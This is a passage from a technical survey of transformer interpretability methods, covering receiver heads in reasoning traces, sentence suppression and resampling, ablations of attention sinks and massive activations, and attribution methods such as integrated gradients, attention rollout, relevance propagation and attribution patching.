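Resampling measures influence without looking inside the model. To see which sentences later text attends to, the researchers averaged each head's attention weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences. For each sentence, they then averaged the attention it received from later ones, leaving out its nearest neighbours. A head that concentrates on a few sentences produces a few large values among many small ones, which gives a high kurtosis:

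$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2\right)^2}$$

Here $r_j$ is the average attention that sentence $j$ receives, and $\bar r$ is the mean of $r_j$ over all $n$ sentences. If half of 100 sentences receive 0.0001 and the other half 0.0002, the kurtosis is 1. If 99 receive 0.0001 and one receives 0.001, the kurtosis is 98.

*Thought Anchors* calls the attention heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so how concentrated a head's attention is stays fairly stable across problems. The top 16 heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the correlation was already 0.45 for randomly chosen heads.

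Plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks received the most attention from these heads, while computations received little. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also found that, in a smaller 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, many of the sentences these heads attended to strongly were about planning or self-reflection. But sentences that receive a lot of attention don't always have much influence on the answer. In DeepSeek-14B, self-checks were among the most attended sentences but had relatively little influence when measured by resampling.

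High kurtosis could also come from a sink. A sentence in these traces has about 29 tokens, so one sink with an average weight of 0.3 would give its sentence an average of about 0.01, far more than an ordinary sentence receives. Secondary sinks are probably too rare to explain most of the pattern, since this model's MATH traces average fewer than one each. Still, researchers should check whether a single token causes a peak in a receiver head before concluding that later text uses the sentence.

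Masking receiver heads had a much weaker effect than masking retrieval heads. The researchers ran the model 16 times on each of 32 problems and compared receiver heads with other heads from the same layers:

| Heads masked (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference is clear only at 512 heads, when the model has lost more than a quarter of its heads. A model has many chances to correct mistakes in a reasoning trace, which may explain why so many heads must be removed before an effect appears. The experiment shows that the heads are somewhat more important than others, but not that they are more important because they attend to particular sentences.

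The authors also note that a sentence's position in the trace can affect its score. Suppose the heads divide their attention between two sentences early in a trace and among ten later. Each early sentence gets half of the attention for a while, but each late one never gets more than about a tenth. Sentences near the end have an opposite advantage, because only nearby sentences follow them, and nearby sentences tend to attend to them more. These two effects may not cancel, and the researchers corrected for them only by ignoring the nearest sentences. They report finding no sign that position invalidates their results, but sentence types also tend to occur at different points in a trace, so some of the differences between types could still come from position.

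### Suppressing attention to a sentence

To find links between particular sentences, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token. They used the same KL divergence as before, but between next-token predictions, and averaged its logarithm over the tokens of each later sentence.

In the binary digits example, suppression linked sentence 12, where the model decides to check its answer of 20 bits, to sentence 43, where it states the new result of 19, and to sentence 66, where it suggests that leading zeros explain the difference. Suppression is meant to isolate the direct effect, whereas resampling would also capture indirect effects through the sentences in between.

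But the model never had a sentence hidden from it in this way during training, so a large change in its predictions may partly reflect the unfamiliar input. The paper acknowledges this and therefore checks its results against resampling, which doesn't have this problem.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | Traces with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 19 of 20 |
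| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | Not reported |
| Receiver-head scores and resampling | 0.22 | 18 of 20 |
| Receiver-head scores and suppression | 0.19 | Not reported |

The agreement is consistent but weak. A rank correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. The authors argue that this is substantial because the methods measure different things and resampling is noisy. Their argument reasonably supports the claim that the methods have something in common, but it doesn't justify using receiver-head attention as a substitute for measuring influence.

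### Replications and criticism

Some of the agreement between suppression and resampling may come from distance alone. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) notes that removing a sentence naturally affects nearby sentences more than distant ones, so it counts a link only if the effect is at least eight times the average for sentence pairs at the same distance. *Thought Anchors* didn't correct for distance when it compared the two measures. If both decline with distance, they will correlate even if they identify different sentences as important.

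*ReasoningFlow* (2026) repeated the suppression analysis in Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, using competition mathematics and science questions, and tested whether the suppression scores could predict annotated links between reasoning steps. The scores did no better than linking each step to the most recent ones. This is evidence against using them to identify which steps support which in the argument. It doesn't show that they misrepresent the model's computation, because the annotations describe how the steps relate as an argument, and a model may not compute a step from the sentences that logically support it.

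*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that suppression compares whole distributions of possible tokens rather than measuring the effect on the sentence the model generated. For example, suppose suppression leaves the probability that the next token is "19" at 0.6 but shifts some of the remaining probability from "20" to "18". The measured effect would be above zero even though the model remained just as likely to write "19".

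Resampling can also understate the importance of a sentence's idea, because a model that omits a plan in one place may state it three sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, which shares authors with *Thought Anchors*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the content no longer appeared anywhere in the trace. Important planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

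They also found that inserting text the model hadn't produced itself had smaller and less stable effects than resampling. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues explain that such text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it. Editing a sentence by hand can therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much later steps depend on it.

Late sentences can also influence the reasoning without influencing the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step in several model families. The probability often settled in a single step, well before the end of the trace, and did not change afterward. Stopping near that step shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of performance. A self-check written after that step may draw heavily on an earlier calculation,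 and later sentences may attend to the check, even though the answer would be the same without it.

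## Measuring influence by ablation

Resampling a sentence in a reasoning trace is one form of ablation. Researchers can also ablate a single token, or only its key or value, and measure how much the prediction changes. The result depends on what they remove, so the same token can appear to have no influence in one test and a large influence in another, and both results can be correct.

### What each intervention removes

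| Intervention on a token | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Everything about the token | The other tokens, but later ones move forward by one index |
| Put another token in its place | The token's identity | The length of the text and every index |
| Block attention to it, with rescaling | Its keys and values, for all later tokens | The other tokens, which take over its attention |
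| Block attention to it, without rescaling | What it supplies | The other weights, which no longer sum to 1 |
| Set its value vectors to zero | What it supplies | All attention weights in that layer |
| Set its hidden state to zero | Everything it holds at that layer | A state that the model never produces by itself |
| Set its hidden state to a mean | What is specific to this text | What is the same in most texts |
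| Insert its hidden state from another text | What it acquired from this text | Its place, with content from the other text |
| Evict it from the cache | Its keys and values, for tokens still to come | Its effect on tokens that have already attended to it |

Researchers also call blocking attention "attention knockout". They set the token's scores to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens, and the softmax then divides the token's share among the others. A knockout can cover a single pair of tokens, for example by stopping the final token from attending to a full stop. This closes the direct route between them, but information can still travel through a third token that attends to the full stop. Evicting a token from the cache is a knockout for all tokens generated afterwards. Xiao and colleagues ruined Llama-2-13B's predictions by evicting the first four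 tokens.

For a head with output $o_i$, let $a_{im}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to the ablated token $m$, and $v_m$ that token's value. The two main ways of removing the token's contribution give

$$\text{value set to zero: } o_i - a_{im}v_m \qquad\qquad \text{attention blocked, with rescaling: } \frac{o_i - a_{im}v_m}{1-a_{im}}$$

Blocking attention to a token without rescaling the remaining weights gives the same output as setting the token's value to zero. Rescaling divides that output by $1-a_{im}$, which matters little unless the token is a strong sink.

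Inserting a state from another text is the usual form of activation patching. The researcher runs the model on text B and stores the token's hidden state, then runs it on text A and inserts the stored state at the same place. If $D$ is the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers, the effect of the patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_A}{D_B - D_A}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the prediction, and an effect of 1 means it moved the prediction to that of text B. If the difference is 3.0 for text A, −2.0 for text B and 0.8 after the patch, the effect is 0.44, so patching this one token moved the prediction almost halfway. Researchers can also patch only the token's key or only its value.

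### When two interventions disagree

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that the attention pattern would be the same whether a sink only holds unneeded attention or the model stores information there for later. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used ablations to tell the two cases apart in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*.

They first trained a one-layer model to leave some tokens unchanged and turn others into zero, so attention had to add nothing to the first group and cancel the second. The model could attend to an extra token at index 0, which was the same in every sequence. After training, 99.3% of the attention from tokens that had to stay unchanged went to this extra token, compared with 1.2% from the others. Its value vector was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary token's.

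| Intervention on the extra token | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 |
| Block attention to it, with rescaling | 0.144 |
| Give it an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |

Setting the token's value to zero had no effect because the token supplied almost nothing. Blocking attention to it multiplied the error by almost eight, because the tokens that normally attended to it had to attend to ordinary tokens instead. Researchers need both tests, because with only the first they would call the token irrelevant, and with only the second they might conclude that it supplied important information.

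Fesser and colleagues then ran these tests on pretrained vision transformers and measured how much the final representations of the image patches changed. Some sinks had very short values and behaved like the extra token in the small model. Others had values of ordinary length, and setting these to zero changed the representations substantially. Replacing such a value with a sink's value from another image changed the representations much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. These sinks therefore seem to supply mostly a constant vector.

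This is better evidence for the constant-bias account than zeroing massive activations, which changes a sink's key as well as its value. Here the attention weights in the ablated layer stayed fixed, so the damage had to start with the missing vector. However, these models have no causal mask, and the researchers measured changes in representations, not predictions, so a full stop in a language model could behave differently.

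### Content, position, keys and values

Four narrower tests can show why a token draws attention and what it supplies. Consider a restaurant review that contains the sentence "The soup was cold." and ends with "Overall, the meal was". The full stop after "cold" is at index 40. The model's score for "bad" is 3.0 higher than its score for "good". The results below are invented, and each change to keys or values applies to every head:

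| Change to the full stop | What it tests | Attention received in one head | Lead of "bad" over "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| Put a semicolon in its place | Content | 0.38 | 2.9 |
| Rotate its keys as if it were at index 20 | Position | 0.39 | 3.0 |
| Use the average keys of ordinary words | Keys | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| Use its values from "The soup was superb." | Values | 0.40 | 0.8 |

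These results would mean that the full stop is a summary token. A semicolon in the same place has the same effect, so the token's identity matters little. Its exact position also matters little. It draws attention because of something else in its key, which must come from the surrounding text. Its values carry the opinion about the soup, since values from the favourable sentence move the prediction towards "good". Using those values lowers the lead more than the key test does, because it adds evidence for "good", while the key test only removes evidence for "bad".

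Other results would lead to different conclusions:

- If the semicolon received an attention weight of only 0.02, the full stop's identity would be one reason for the attention. The test would still say nothing about content acquired from the sentence. To test that, one could replace "cold" and keep the full stop.
- If rotating the keys reduced the attention, the distance between the full stop and later tokens would matter.
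- If changing the keys altered the prediction but swapping the values did not, the full stop would have influence mainly because it holds attention. Setting its values to zero would then separate a resting place, where the prediction would stay the same, from a constant bias, where it would change.
- If changing the keys had no effect on the prediction but swapping the values did, other tokens could probably supply the same information once they received the attention.
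- If neither mattered, the full stop would receive a lot of attention without affecting this prediction.

The position test needs care in models with rotary encodings. If $R_i$ is the rotation for index $i$, the score before division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is

$$(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\,k_j)$$

Adding 20 to every index leaves $j-i$ unchanged, so it can't affect any attention score. The researcher has to change the indices of only some tokens. In GPT-2, the researcher can instead give the token a different position vector. Researchers used this method to show that the first token's position makes it a sink.

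Swapping two tokens is a less precise test because it changes the content of two positions at once. Kiya and colleagues swapped BOS with the token at position 16 in three models. BOS was still a sink, and so was the ordinary token that replaced it at the start, though sink strength varied by model. Swapping works well for measuring the attention at each position, but if the prediction changed, it would be impossible to tell which position had caused the change.

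### Zeroing massive activations

In the best-known ablation of a sink in the middle of a text, Sun and colleagues zeroed LLaMA2-7B's massive activations, which ruined its predictions. Setting the activations to their means instead did no harm. Both results held on Wikipedia text, web pages and books.

The experiment does not show what the first full stop contributes, because the researchers changed all the massive activations in each text together. Each text had up to four, two on the starting token and two on the first full stop or line break, so the damage could come entirely from the starting token. Setting only the full stop's two values to zero would isolate its influence.

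The result also doesn't hold for every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment in many models, with BOS at the front. Perplexity on Wikipedia text changed by very different amounts:

| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
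| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the activations to their means barely changed perplexity in any of these models, but zeroing them raised Mistral-7B's perplexity to 26 million. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 33,000 possible tokens would give a perplexity of about 33,000, so the model with zeroed activations gave the correct tokens far less probability, on average, than uniform guessing would.

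Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would fail. Models whose massive activations appear abruptly, stay constant and then disappear abruptly tended to degrade most, but there were exceptions. In Falcon-2-11B, the activations grow in several steps over the middle layers. The team intervened in only one layer, so later layers may have produced large values again. Repeating the intervention in every layer would test this.

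Ablation can sharply reduce accuracy even in very large models. When Oh and colleagues zeroed the few rows of weights that create massive activations in Llama-3.1-405B, its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 81.3% to 38.1%.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a token in the middle. Owen and colleagues calculated separate means for starting tokens and later ones, but their zeroing results combine both. Oh and colleagues found that in Mistral-7B, the first full stop loses its massive activations when the text starts with BOS. The very high perplexity in the table therefore probably reflects only the loss of the BOS sink.

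### Reducing attention to sinks in the middle

*Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* tested later sinks separately from the first token. It scaled down the attention to these sinks by a fixed factor, rather than removing them, and divided the freed attention among the non-sink tokens in proportion to the attention they already had. Suppose a token gives 0.5 of its attention to BOS, 0.3 to a full stop and 0.2 to other words. Halving the full stop's share raises the other words' total from 0.2 to 0.35.

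They made this change in one head of Llama2-7B-chat at a time and tested the model on the MMLU exam. Accuracy rose in more than 76.8% of cases but fell by up to 0.39% for some heads. They conclude that most sinks in the middle or later parts of a text divert attention from more useful tokens.

The single-head results support this only weakly. Accuracy rose for 76.8% of the heads, whereas random effects would raise it for about half. But the tests used the same questions for every head, so a few questions that happen to benefit from any small disturbance could raise the score for many heads at once.

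The researchers then used a small held-out set of questions to choose the heads that benefited, and applied the change to all of these together. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice datasets rose as follows, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Original | Attention to later sinks reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 62.08% | 63.80% |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 65.79% | 68.40% |
| Llama-30B | 61.89% | 69.19% |

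These gains show that the model can predict well when the chosen heads give less attention to later sinks. That attention still influences predictions, since reducing it changes accuracy. The held-out questions came from the datasets used in the test, so part of the gain may come from fitting the heads to those tasks.

The gain could come from the weaker sinks, the extra attention to other words, or both. Shrinking the sinks' values by the same factor would reduce their contribution without giving other words more attention. If this left accuracy unchanged, the extra attention would be the likely cause. In Llama2-13B-chat, the gain shrank from 2.61 points without worked examples to 0.30 with five. This may be because sinks help keep examples apart, as the tag account suggests, but the examples also raised the original accuracy, which left less room for improvement.

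Ablating attention to a token in one head can have a very different effect from ablating it in every head. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing BOS can substantially degrade models trained with it, even though many of the heads that attend to it seem redundant. A model may still work when almost any single head stops attending to a full stop, but fail when all of them do.

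### Removing the most attended tokens from image generators

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) reports a more systematic test on Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator that turns noise into an image over many steps. The words of the prompt and the patches of the image form one sequence, with no causal mask. At each step, Wu and Summa found the token that received the most attention in each head of layer 12 and blocked attention to it. These tokens had received 9.5% of the attention on average, and almost all belonged to the prompt.

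The images matched their prompts about as well as before. Over 553 prompts, the average match score changed by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to 0.0007), and the researchers treated changes below 0.002 as negligible. Blocking the top token in three layers at once gave a similar result. Blocking more tokens did lower the score from a model trained to predict which images people prefer. That score fell by 0.005 more than it did with the same number of random tokens when 10 were blocked, and by 0.020 more when 50 were blocked.

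Blocking the most attended token changed the images themselves a great deal. The average visual distance from the original image was 0.347 when Wu and Summa blocked that token and 0.053 when they blocked a random one. When they installed the intervention code without activating it, every image was pixel-for-pixel identical to the original, so installing the code did not cause the changes.

The most attended token had a large influence on the image but little measurable effect on its quality. A prompt allows many good images, so a model can draw a different one without lowering the quality. Language tasks often allow fewer good outputs. If the correct answer is an access code, for example, changing one character makes it wrong.

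The comparison with random tokens also needs a stricter control. The sequence has more than 4,000 tokens, so a random one usually receives a tiny share of the attention. Blocking it therefore disturbs the model less than blocking a sink, whether or not sinks have a special function. A fairer control would block random tokens that together received as much attention as the sink.

The lack of a causal mask may explain part of this robustness. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on language models that fill in a whole text over several steps. Masking their main sinks reduced performance only slightly, whereas removing sinks from models that generate one token at a time can reduce it severely. Models without a causal mask process the whole sequence repeatedly, and each token can receive information from both sides, so they have more ways to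 compensate for a missing token.

### Unfamiliar internal states

An ablation can harm a model because it creates a state that never occurred in training. Setting a token's hidden state to zero is particularly risky. In a LLaMA model, the token's key is then also zero, and so are the attention scores it receives. Many scores between ordinary tokens in LLaMA2-7B are negative, so the ablated token could receive a lot of attention in the next layer while contributing nothing.

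The second small model that Fesser and colleagues trained shows how misleading zeroing can be. It had two layers and had to find one particular token in each sequence and add a transformed copy of it to every token. In both layers, the selected token received more than 90% of the attention. The table gives the error after each change to this token in one layer:

| Intervention on the selected token | Error, layer 1 | Error, layer 2 |
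|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Set its value to zero | 4.37 | 3.07 |
| Block attention to it, with rescaling | 0.59 | 2.27 |
| Use the value of the selected token from another sequence | 0.10 | 1.95 |

The swap test shows that layer 2 passes on the selected token's content. In layer 2, the swap made the model produce nearly the right output for the other sequence, and the error against that output fell from 1.91 to 0.23. In layer 1, the swap reduced the error only to 1.87. Layer 1 appears to matter more in the zeroing test, but zeroing the value there mostly disrupts later computation.

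A mean state or a state from another text is therefore usually a better replacement than zero. A mean can also be unlike any state the model normally produces, because it averages many different states. Applying the same replacement to an ordinary token in the same text shows how much damage the procedure does by itself.

### Compensation, rescaling and redundant tokens

Ablation can understate a token's normal contribution because other parts of the model can make up for what was removed, an effect called self-repair. A new sink can also replace an old one. For example, after researchers mask the existing sinks among image patches, other patches develop huge hidden states.

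It helps to run the ablation twice, once normally and once with the attention weights in later layers fixed at their original values. If the prediction changes more with the weights fixed, the model was compensating in the normal run by attending to other tokens. Fixing the attention weights can't reveal compensation in feed-forward blocks, so those need a separate test.

An ablation can have an incomplete effect even if the model didn't compensate for it. In GPT-2, removing the query bias or the main key entries left part of the first token's sink in place. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* concludes that other components also contribute to the sink, and they may have done so before the ablation.

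Retraining gives a model still more opportunity to compensate. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gates on its attention output, the number of sinks with very short value vectors fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but the number that supply a shared vector rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Comparing models trained with and without gates therefore can't measure what the original sinks contributed, because the gated model has learned a different solution.

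Rescaling is easier to deal with. Comparing a test that sets the token's value to zero with one that blocks attention to it shows how much of the damage comes from the attention that other tokens gain. The effects of losing the value and rescaling the attention may not add up to the total damage, because later layers respond nonlinearly.

Two tokens can also hold the same information, so that removing either one changes little while removing both changes a lot. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the effects of removing each token alone and $E_{12}$ is the effect of removing both, the quantity

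$$E_{12} - E_1 - E_2$$

is positive when the tokens back each other up. In the story about John and Mary from Tigges and colleagues, it is zero, because replacing the values of the words and the commas together had the same effect as the two separate replacements added up. The words and the commas therefore seem to have made separate contributions, at least with the attention weights fixed.

Sinks may be much more redundant. The starting token and the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B supply nearly the same vector, so either can replace the other. Suppose they receive 0.5 and 0.3 of a head's attention, and the other words receive the remaining 0.2. Blocking the full stop raises the starting token's share to 0.71 and the other words' share to only 0.29. Blocking both sinks raises the other words' share to 1. Ablating the full stop alone could therefore have little effect, even though the two sinks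 together are essential.

### The untested influence of secondary sinks

Wong and colleagues left open the question of how secondary sinks affect generated text and task performance, and no later study seems to have answered it.

The token swaps that Wong and colleagues used to prevent secondary sinks could be adapted for this purpose, but replacing a token's whole state would also remove any summary it held. A narrower intervention would remove only the vector that the feed-forward block in layer 22 of DeepSeek-14B adds to each token that will become a sink. Researchers could then let the model continue its reasoning many times with and without this vector and compare the answers. Ordinary line breaks in the same traces could serve as a control.

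Secondary sinks are rare in DeepSeek-14B's traces and draw less attention than BOS, so the effect of ablating them may be small and require many continuations to detect. If the answers stayed the same, the researchers would also have to check whether BOS had taken over the missing attention. For the result to suggest that the model never needed the secondary sinks, BOS must not have taken over that attention.

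## Measuring influence by attribution

Measuring every token's influence by ablation takes one run of the model per token. Attribution methods instead use a scoring rule to divide credit for a prediction among all tokens, often in only one or two runs. Different rules can give the same token very different scores, as happened with BERT's separator token, [SEP].

### One separator under four measures

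BERT can process two passages at once, with a [SEP] token after each. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the two [SEP] tokens, which would get only 1/64 of it in a 128-token segment if attention were uniform.

Clark and colleagues doubted that [SEP] was a summary token, because more than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other [SEP]. They also found that specialised heads attended to [SEP] when their function did not apply. For example, in a head that links direct objects to their verbs, most words other than nouns attended to [SEP].

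They then computed how much BERT's loss $L$ (its error at filling in hidden words) would change per unit of attention weight. From layer 5 onward, this gradient was very small for [SEP]. They took this as a sign that attending more or less to [SEP] hardly changes BERT's output. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output for token $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i\cdot v_j$$

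The gradient with respect to an attention weight measures the effect of changing that weight alone, which softmax doesn't allow. If a small share $\delta$ of the attention moves from [SEP], at index $m$, to a word at index $k$, the loss changes by about $\delta\,g_i\cdot(v_k-v_m)$. This change can be large even when $g_i\cdot v_m$ is zero. The small gradient is therefore good evidence that [SEP] supplies little, but not that BERT could do without it.

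*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the length of the vector each token adds to a head's output, including the effect of the output matrix. [SEP] added little despite its high attention weights. The more attention it received, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for other words.

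A fourth measure removes the part of the attention that cancels out. A head's output is the product $AV$, where $A$ contains the attention weights and $V$ has one value vector per row. If a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries, some combinations of the value vectors add up to zero. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, subtracted the part of each row of $A$ that follows such combinations:

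$$A^{\perp} = A - P(A), \qquad A^{\perp}V = AV$$

Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2 and the attention weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their effective weights are 0, 0.06 and 0.12. Both sets of weights give an output of 0.3, but the first token's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.

In a sentence-similarity task, this correction reduced the share of attention maps with a vertical stripe pattern from 35.5% to 13.6%. In SST-2, a sentiment task, the share fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%. SST-2 sentences are short, which may leave fewer combinations that cancel.

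| Measure | What it describes | Result for [SEP] |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Share of attention received | Over half in layers 6 to 10 |
| Gradient for the weight | Change in loss per unit of weight | Very small from layer 5 |
| Weight times vector length | Size of what the token adds | Small |
| Effective attention | Weight that remains after removing what cancels | No longer prominent in four of five tasks |

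The last two measures give different results for [CLS], the token at the start of BERT's input. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it added little, but its effective attention was about as high as its ordinary attention, possibly because effective attention depends on whether other values can cancel a token's value, not on its length. If the three values above were (0.1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), the first token would keep its full weight of 0.8 but add a vector of length 0.08.

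Researchers also debated whether attention can explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, an older design than the transformer. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of removing the word was only about 0.3. They could often find very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected that setting weights by hand disconnects them from the network that computes them. They gave the weights to a simple classifier that processed each word without context, to test whether the weights were useful to it. On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with weights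 trained to differ from them. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, even though other weights could produce the same predictions.

Attention can also fail to predict what a newer model does. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that forbid a model from using a certain word. When the model was most inclined to use the word, its mention in the instruction received an average attention of 0.012 if the model obeyed and 0.011 if it didn't. "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These averages over heads could hide a difference in a few heads.

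### Gradients

The simplest attribution rule for tokens multiplies a token's vector $x_j$ by the gradient of the output $f$, such as the model's score for one possible next token:

$$R_j = x_j\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

If $f$ were linear, gradient times input would give the exact effect of setting $x_j$ to zero, but in a transformer it can be very misleading. It measures the effect of lengthening or shortening a hidden state, and normalisation removes changes in length before the layer computes the token's key and value. If a full stop affects the prediction only through attention in the next layer, its hidden state gets a score of almost zero, however much the prediction depends on it.

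Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j-x'_j)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

The token scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and its output on the baseline $x'$. The scores depend on the baseline, which can be a zero vector, a padding token or another text.

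### Attention rollout

A token can influence the output through several layers of attention. Attention rollout, proposed by Abnar and Zuidema in 2020, follows these routes by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers:

$$\tilde A^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\,\tilde A^{(l-1)}$$

The calculation starts from the identity matrix, in which each token gets all the credit for itself.

Rollout handles sinks badly in models with a causal mask. The first token attends only to itself, so it keeps all the credit that reaches it. If every other token gives the first token half of its attention in each layer, rollout assigns the first token 99.9% of the credit after ten layers. A common variant averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, but the first token still gets 94%. A summary stored at a full stop in the middle of the sequence would therefore get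 almost no credit, even if the prediction depended on it.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also objects that rollout ignores value vectors and feed-forward blocks. Rollout gives a sink whose value vector is zero as much credit as a token with the same attention weights and a long value vector.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each step according to what each input contributed. For a linear layer, the rule is

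$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\sum_k z_{kj}\big)}\,R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ adds to unit $j$, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs add 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient implementation that multiplies the input by a modified gradient, so one backward pass scores every token.

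Attention needs its own rule because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the text. One version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and passes all relevance to the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half to each. Leaving out $\varepsilon$, the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ receives

$$R_{a_{ij}} = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij}v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}\,R_{o_{ip}}$$

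where $p$ runs over the entries of the head's output. AttnLRP then passes this relevance back through the softmax to the attention scores:

$$R_{s_{ij}} = s_{ij}\Big(R_{a_{ij}} - a_{ij}\sum_{w}R_{a_{iw}}\Big)$$

CP-LRP gives no relevance to a sink with a value of zero, although that sink reduces what other tokens contribute. AttnLRP can register this effect, because the second term in the softmax rule depends on the sink's weight. But the result also depends on the absolute size of the scores, which has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a sink with a value of zero gets 0.8 of the attention and a word gets 0.2, and the head's output has relevance 1:

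| Score of the sink | Score of the word | Relevance of the sink's score | Relevance of the word's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | −0.55 | 0 |
| 0 | −1.39 | 0 | −0.55 |

Subtracting 1.39 from both scores leaves the weights and the output unchanged, but moves all the negative relevance from the sink to the word.

You et al. prove that a similar problem occurs with multiplication. When a network computes the product of 2, 3 and 4, AttnLRP gives them relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 and 4 first. In both cases, setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24.

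### When a sink holds nearly all the attention

Strong sinks expose another weakness of gradients. The slope of the softmax with respect to a token's own score is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s} = a(1-a)$$

The slope is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, where raising the score or lowering it slightly leaves the token with nearly all the attention.

For a large decrease, however, the gradient can be inaccurate. Suppose a full stop has a weight of 0.99 in one head, and replacing its key lowers its score by 10. Its weight then falls to 0.004. The gradient predicts a decrease of only 10 × 0.0099, or about 0.1, which is a tenth of the actual decrease. An attribution that relies on this gradient will greatly understate the effect of removing the token's key. The gradients that Clark and colleagues computed for [SEP] don't have this problem, because they are taken with respect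 to the attention weight and so don't pass through the softmax.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied the problem in attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. It estimates the effect of replacing an internal vector $n$ with the vector $n'$ from another text:

$$\hat I = (n'-n)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial n}$$

Here $\mathcal L$ measures the behaviour of interest, such as the difference between two answers' scores. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component. Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, and Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron-token combinations for a 1,024-token prompt.

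Their correction, part of a method called AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for what comes after it. For the key of token $j$, this gives

$$\hat I_{k_j} = \sum_i (a'_i-a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a_i}$$

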